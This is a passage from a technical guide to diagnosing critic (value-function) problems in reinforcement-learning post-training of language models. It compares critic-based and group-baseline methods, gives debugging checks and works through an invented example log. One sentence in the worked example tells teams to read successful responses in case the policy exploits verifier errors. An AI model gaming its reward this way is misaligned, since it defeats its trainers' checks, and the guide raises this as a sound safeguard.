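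The formula for λ has the same form as *VAPO*'s, with 0.4 in place of 0.05. At the first token, the final reward therefore keeps a weight of about 8 percent instead of two billionths. On the set of 1,460 problems, the model learned faster with this setting than with λ = 1. The setting also avoided much of the decline on AIME that occurred with a fixed λ of 0.99.

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Both methods used the same total number of responses, but BPCO sampled one per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 40,300 maths problems, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The two methods were about equal with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

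They also tested an older critic recipe that differed from BPCO only in its unbounded predictions and whitened advantages. Like BPCO, it used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a length-dependent λ for the policy. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its AIME score stopped improving after the first 100 steps. A team that drops its critic after a run like this may only have needed to change those two implementation details.

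The comparison with Dr. GRPO has two weaknesses. It leaves out the resources used to train the critic, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. And because Dr. GRPO used 16 responses per prompt, each of its batches contained only a sixteenth as many prompts. The variance formula from Choi and colleagues suggests that Dr. GRPO might have done better with smaller groups. In their experiments, groups of two with a simple mean baseline scored 56.4 on one model and 48.3 on another. DAPO, a more elaborate GRPO variant, scored 56.8 and 48.0 with groups of eight.

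The test with open-ended prompts most closely resembles training with human feedback. A frozen 4-billion-parameter language model graded each response against a rubric. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar reward.

### Choosing for a particular run

The case for a critic is strongest when responses take a lot of compute to generate and vary widely in length, as in agent training. Sampling a group of responses for each prompt then uses much of the compute available for sampling, and hardware sits idle until the slowest response finishes. Teams that can sample only one response per prompt have no group mean to use as a baseline, so they need a good critic or another estimate of each prompt's difficulty.

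When responses are short, take little compute to generate and can be scored by a verifier, the group mean is the better default. A critic has to improve on it by enough to justify almost twice the training memory. To test this before the main run, a team can warm up a critic on responses from the frozen policy and compare its squared error on held-out prompts with that of the leave-one-out group mean. If the critic has the larger error even late in the response, using it at λ = 1 will probably add noise.

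A team with a working GRPO run and spare GPUs can try TETHER with little risk, because it starts from the group mean. The fitted weight also gives some evidence about whether the critic is worth keeping. If the weight stays near 0, the critic adds almost nothing. But a high weight doesn't prove that the critic gives useful credit to individual tokens. In the example above, the best weight was 0.61 for predictions made before the response began. Fitting separate weights for early and late tokens, which Venkatraman and colleagues suggest as future work, would help show whether the critic gives useful token-level credit.

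Some of these methods need changes in human-feedback training. BPCO's bounded critic usually isn't an option without a known reward range. There is usually no correct answer to show the critic, but the other responses to the prompt and their scores are still available. TETHER's least-squares fit works with continuous rewards. With a KL penalty on each token, the group baseline should use the average penalized return from the current position onward, because the whole response's total includes penalties on earlier tokens.

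## Finding the fault in a run: an order of checks

Before a team replaces a critic that looks bad, it should check that the critic is really at fault. The metric may be wrong, or the code may be training a sound critic on the wrong tokens. The following checks start with the cheapest:

1. Is the metric right? Recompute explained variance (EV) and the mean error from stored predictions and observed returns.
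2. Is the data right? Print one response token by token, with its mask, rewards, predictions and targets.
3. Is the critic late? See whether returns exceed predictions in batch after batch while the reward rises.
4. Is the critic biased? Average the errors by token position and by prompt.
5. Is the task uninformative? Compare the variance of rewards within prompts with their total variance.

The order matters because a fault that an early check would find can look like one that a later check is meant to find. For example, a mask error can produce a sloping position profile, and a critic that lags behind the policy can look biased towards some prompts if the policy improves faster on others. The fifth check can come earlier in a run that already samples groups of responses, because it takes almost no extra work there.

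### What to log, and under which names

A useful log contains the reward with and without penalties, the return variance, the value loss, the explained variance, the mean error before whitening, the value clip fraction and the share of truncated responses. Saving whole batches also helps. For 512 responses of 4,000 tokens, the token IDs, masks, rewards and predictions take about 33 MB at four bytes per entry.

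The main libraries log only some of these quantities:

| Quantity | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| score before penalties | `objective/scores` | `reward` | `critic/score/mean` |
| score minus KL penalties | `objective/rlhf_reward` | `return` | `critic/rewards/mean` |
| value loss | `loss/value_avg` | `critic_loss` | `critic/vf_loss` |
| value clip fraction | `val/clipfrac_avg` | none | `critic/vf_clipfrac` |
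| mean prediction | none | `values` | `critic/values/mean` |
| mean training target | none | none | `critic/returns/mean` |
| explained variance | none | none | `critic/vf_explained_var` |

The TRL names come from Hugging Face's current documentation. Older versions of TRL also logged EV, as `ppo/val/var_explained`, according to Hugging Face's *Logging*. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes its metrics only in general terms, so the names in the OpenRLHF column come from OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer*, whose trainer has a similar layout. These names need checking against the installed version of OpenRLHF. Most of the verl names appear in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, which adapts verl's metric function. The names for value loss and clip fraction are the ones used in verl's 2025 releases.

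A documented metric may be missing from the log. The description of ModelScope's function lists explained variance and the mean prediction, but the code computes neither. The `critic/` prefix doesn't mean that a run has a critic, because the same function also uses it for rewards in runs without one.

NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* documents a fuller set of metrics for another library, including `critic/explained_var`, `critic/values_mean` and `critic/returns_mean`. That library computes explained variance using the GAE returns, and the example configuration sets λ to 0.95, so the metric is misleading unless the run sets a separate λ of 1 for the critic.

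The mean advantage that verl logs doesn't show the critic's mean error, because verl whitens the advantages before returning them. Their logged mean is therefore close to 0 however far the critic lags. At λ = 1, subtracting the mean prediction from the mean target gives the mean error.

The same subtraction can mislead with OpenDILab's metrics, because the code averages `return` over responses and `values` over tokens. Suppose half the responses are correct and have 100 tokens each, and the other half are wrong and have 900 each. The average return is 0.5, but a perfect critic's average prediction is 0.1, so the difference is 0.4 even though the critic has no error. The code also logs the critic's predictions while the critic is training on the batch, so a critic that lags appears to lag less than it does.

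### Testing the metric

A quick test is whether the logged loss equals $(1-\mathrm{EV})\operatorname{Var}(G)+\bar e^{\,2}$, as the value-loss identity requires. If it is exactly half that, the code multiplies the loss by one half. Any other mismatch means that the loss and the explained variance were computed from different tokens, targets or predictions, or that value clipping has raised the loss.

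Metrics computed from λ = 0.95 targets can also satisfy the identity, so a second test is necessary. It starts from a saved batch in which about half the responses are correct, replaces the critic's predictions with 0.2 or 0.8, chosen at random for each response, and recomputes the advantages, targets and EV. With 0/1 rewards and no penalties, EV should be about −0.36. If it is close to 1, the metric uses λ-return targets.

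### Errors that imitate a bad critic

Printing one response exposes several bugs at once. With no discount, a correct printout has these properties:

- The tokens that the mask includes are exactly the ones the policy wrote, from the first to the end token.
- The rewards on those tokens add up to the score minus any penalties.
- The target at the last token equals the reward there, whatever λ is.
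- At λ = 1 with no KL penalty, every token has the same target.

In multi-turn tasks, the best response to print contains a tool call. The mask should leave out the tool's output, but the reward still has to reach the tokens before that output. The GAE code in verl and NVIDIA's library carries the running totals across the masked tokens so the reward reaches the earlier tokens. If code resets those totals to 0 instead, the tokens before the tool call get a target of 0, even in a successful response.

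**Masks.** A mask is easily one position off, because the model's output at one position predicts the next token. Lambert's code therefore shifts the mask along with the token labels. Without that shift, the loss would skip the first response token and include one token of padding. A loss function in PyTorch takes separate masks for the policy and the critic, so an error can affect only one of them. Both are called padding masks, but "True" marks the tokens to include in the loss, so someone who assumes the opposite would train the critic only on padding.

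One way to test the masks is to overwrite the critic's predictions at every masked position with 1,000 and recompute the advantages, loss and EV. Nothing should change at the remaining tokens. The replacement should be an ordinary number, not NaN, because some code, including verl's, multiplies by the mask, and NaN times 0 is still NaN.

Counting padding in the value loss and explained variance (EV) can make a useless critic look good. Suppose real tokens fill an eighth of the padded batch, and half of them have a return of 1 and the rest 0. A critic that predicts 0.5 on every real token has a value loss of 0.25 and an EV of 0. If the code also counts the padding, with targets and predictions of 0, the loss falls to 0.031 and EV rises to 0.47. Padding the same batch to twice the width reveals the error, because both numbers should stay the same if the code excludes padding.

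**Reward position.** Lambert also warns against placing the reward in the last column of the batch instead of on the last generated token. In verl, a reward on padding would be lost because the GAE code discards the TD errors at masked positions. Most returns would then be 0, but the logged reward would look normal because it is summed over all columns. Comparing the logged reward with the sum of the rewards inside the mask would reveal the error.

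**Value position.** The prediction for a token must come from the position before it, where the critic hasn't yet seen that token. If the code reads it one position too late, the baseline is $V(s_{t+1})$ instead of $V(s_t)$. With a perfect critic, λ = 1 and one reward at the end,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G-V^\pi(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t,y_t\big]=0.$$

Every token then has an average advantage of 0, however good it is, so the policy has nothing to learn from. EV does not reveal this bug, because the critic predicts returns slightly better with one more token as input. Comparing the first prediction across several responses to the same prompt can reveal it. These predictions should depend only on the prompt, and so should match apart from rounding. With one response per prompt, changing the first response token and rerunning the critic gives the same test.

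**Truncation.** The length limit ends the response, so the value after the last token is 0 whether or not the response was finished. Code for robot simulations often adds the critic's prediction there, because the robot could have continued. In a language-model run, a truncated response with a reward of 0 might then get a final target of 0.4. Comparing the last target with the last reward reveals this. (The prediction does belong there if the system will resume the response in a later batch.)

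Penalties for truncation can cause a different error. OpenRLHF's guide describes a setting that multiplies the reward of a truncated response by a number from 0 to 1. If failures earn −1 and the multiplier is 0.5, a truncated failure earns −0.5, which is better than a finished one. A negative value replaces the reward instead, so a setting of −1 would give both failures the same reward.

**Reward scale.** NVIDIA's example configuration converts rewards from the range 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. If a team warmed up its critic on the original scale, a policy with a 60 percent success rate would have an average return of 0.2, but the critic would predict 0.6 on average. The mean error of −0.4 could look like the error of a critic that hasn't caught up with a fall in returns. Regressing returns on the critic's predictions distinguishes the two cases. A critic that is well calibrated on the old scale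 gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of −1, while a critic that lags by the same amount on every prompt gives a slope near 1.

OpenRLHF also limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10 by default. If a grader outputs percentages, nearly every score would be cut to 10, and the returns would hardly vary. Logging the smallest and largest reward before and after this step reveals the problem.

**Dropout.** Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. OpenDILab's code puts the critic in training mode before each update, which activates any dropout in the model's configuration. If dropout is off, running the critic twice on one batch in that mode, with no update in between, should give the same predictions. A value clip fraction above 0 on the first update is another sign of active dropout. Many recent language models set dropout to 0, but a new value head or adapter may have its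 own setting.

If the policy and critic share a trunk, the weight of the value loss also needs checking. Lambert gives 0.5 to 1 as the typical coefficient. TRL's default is 0.1, but TRL loads the critic as a separate model. The right coefficient depends on the reward scale. If the rewards are multiplied by 8, the critic's gradient on the shared layers eventually becomes 64 times as large, while whitening keeps the policy's advantages the same size, so a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 6.4 at the original scale. Computing the gradient of each loss separately on one batch and comparing their norms in the shared layers shows whether the value loss dominates there.

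### Separating a late critic from a biased one

If the metric and data are correct, a replay of saved batches can show whether the critic is learning too slowly. The replay starts from an earlier critic checkpoint, with its optimizer state, and trains it on the batches in their original order at a higher learning rate. It records the critic's predictions on each batch before training on it. If the mean error shrinks and explained variance holds or improves, the original critic was learning too slowly. The replay needs no new responses and doesn't affect the main run.

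Errors that remain after the replay point to bias. Grouping them by position and by each prompt's earlier success rate shows where the bias is. A Monte Carlo check of just a few of the worst prefixes can then confirm it.

Asynchronous runs can also give the critic outdated data. NVIDIA recommends training on responses at most one step old, because older ones add bias to GAE. Splitting the mean error by response age shows whether this matters in a particular run.

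### Checking whether the task is informative

A critic can't predict noise in the grading. PyTorch's *Debugging RL*, a guide to reinforcement learning in general, recommends checking how predictable the rewards are, because noisy rewards produce noisy value targets. When a language model grades the responses, a team can score each one twice. Half the mean squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of the grading noise. If the noise variance is 0.10 and the returns have a variance of 0.25, no critic can reach an EV above 0.60 on new responses. A reward model that always gives the same response the same score passes this test, but its scores may be wrong.

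The other possibility is that the policy can't do the task. For runs with automatic verifiers where the success rate is flat but the reward isn't zero, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends first checking whether the task is within reach and whether rewards are too sparse. Extra samples help to answer this, because a prompt with no successes in 64 tries probably has a success rate below 5 percent.

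When every reward is 0, Verma's checks include the code that extracts the answer from the response. Reading a few failed responses can show whether this code misses correct answers, which would make an easy task look impossible.

### From symptom to remedy

When the value loss never decreases, walkinglabs' *Training Metrics Glossary* suggests wrong reward scaling, wrong masks or a critic with too little capacity as possible causes. The loss can also stay level because the remaining error comes from randomness in the returns that no critic could predict, so a larger critic should be one of the last things to try.

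| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| high EV, policy not improving | λ-return metric, padding, values read one position late, predictable returns | recompute EV, then compare first predictions | correct the metric or index |
| very negative EV from the start | untrained critic, changed reward scale | fit a line from predictions to returns | warm up or rescale |
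| mean error stays positive as reward rises | slow learning, tight value clip | replay saved batches | raise the critic's learning rate or widen the clip |
| mean error changes with position | reward-model start, ignored length, bad mask | mask test, then Monte Carlo values | fix the mask or train on observed returns |
| errors with opposite signs on different prompts | late or biased critic | replay, then group by earlier success rate | more critic updates |
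| normal reward, returns near 0 | reward on padding | add up rewards inside the mask | move the reward |
| loss changes with padded width | padding in the loss | pad the batch further | mask the loss |
| clipped values on the first update | dropout, outdated stored values | run the critic twice | turn off dropout or refresh the values |
| policy deteriorates despite sound advantages | heavy value loss on a shared trunk | compare gradient norms | lower the coefficient |
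| low EV, reward rising | equally hard prompts, late-decided outcomes | estimate the EV ceiling | leave the critic alone |
| flat reward, no variation within prompts | tasks too hard or too easy, broken extractor | read responses and sample more | change the tasks or grading |

If the critic is adding noise and will take a while to fix, the batch mean can serve as the baseline in the meantime.

### A worked example with invented numbers

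The following log is invented. The run trains on maths problems with a 0/1 verifier, λ = 1 and no KL penalty. Each batch has 512 responses of similar length, and the critic gets four updates per batch with a value-clipping range of 0.2. The value loss, EV and mean advantage are calculated from stored predictions, and the clip fraction comes from the last update. The reward jumped at step 117.

| Step | Reward | Return variance | Value loss | EV | Raw advantage mean | Clip fraction |
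|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.31 | 0.214 | 0.126 | 0.41 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| 120 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.234 | 0.25 | +0.22 | 0.01 |
| 130 | 0.58 | 0.244 | 0.204 | 0.28 | +0.17 | 0.01 |
| 140 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.32 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 0.61 | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.35 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

The value loss nearly doubled between steps 110 and 120, which could suggest that the critic is breaking down. The numbers at step 120 are at least consistent with the identity, which gives 0.75 × 0.248 + 0.22² = 0.234. About 0.048 of the 0.108 increase comes from the offset, 0.040 from the lower EV and 0.020 from the higher return variance.

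Next, the team should check whether the jump in reward is real. It can score the saved responses from step 110 again with the current verifier. If they still average 0.31, the verifier hasn't changed. A switch to easier prompts is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a critic that predicts higher values for easy prompts would have raised its predictions at once. The team should still read some of the newly successful responses, in case the policy has learned to exploit errors in the verifier.

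The mean advantage of +0.22 is more than ten standard errors from zero, so it isn't sampling noise. Subtracting the mean advantage from the mean reward gives the critic's average prediction, which rises from 0.33 at step 120 to 0.41, 0.47 and 0.52. The predictions are approaching the reward, but the critic closes only about 4 percent of the gap per batch.

Almost no predictions reach the value-clipping limit, so clipping isn't slowing the critic down. The average prediction rises by less than 0.01 per batch, and the clipping range is 0.2, so widening the range would do very little.

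The most likely diagnosis is therefore that the critic lags behind the policy because its learning rate is too low or it gets too few updates. The drop in explained variance leaves some doubt, because an equal lag on every prompt would have left it unchanged. The policy probably improved more on some prompts than on others, but the critic could also be unable to distinguish the prompts that improved from the rest.

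Replaying the saved batches from step 110 with three times the learning rate would test this. If the critic closes 12 percent of the gap per batch, the advantage mean at step 130 should be about +0.06 instead of +0.17, and EV should be above 0.28. That result would justify raising the learning rate in the main run. If the mean shrinks but EV stays low, the critic is missing a difference between prompts, and the next step is to group the errors by prompt. If neither changes much, the next setting to check is the critic's gradient clipping. Training can continue during the replay, because at λ = 1 the critic's lag mainly adds noise to the policy's updates.
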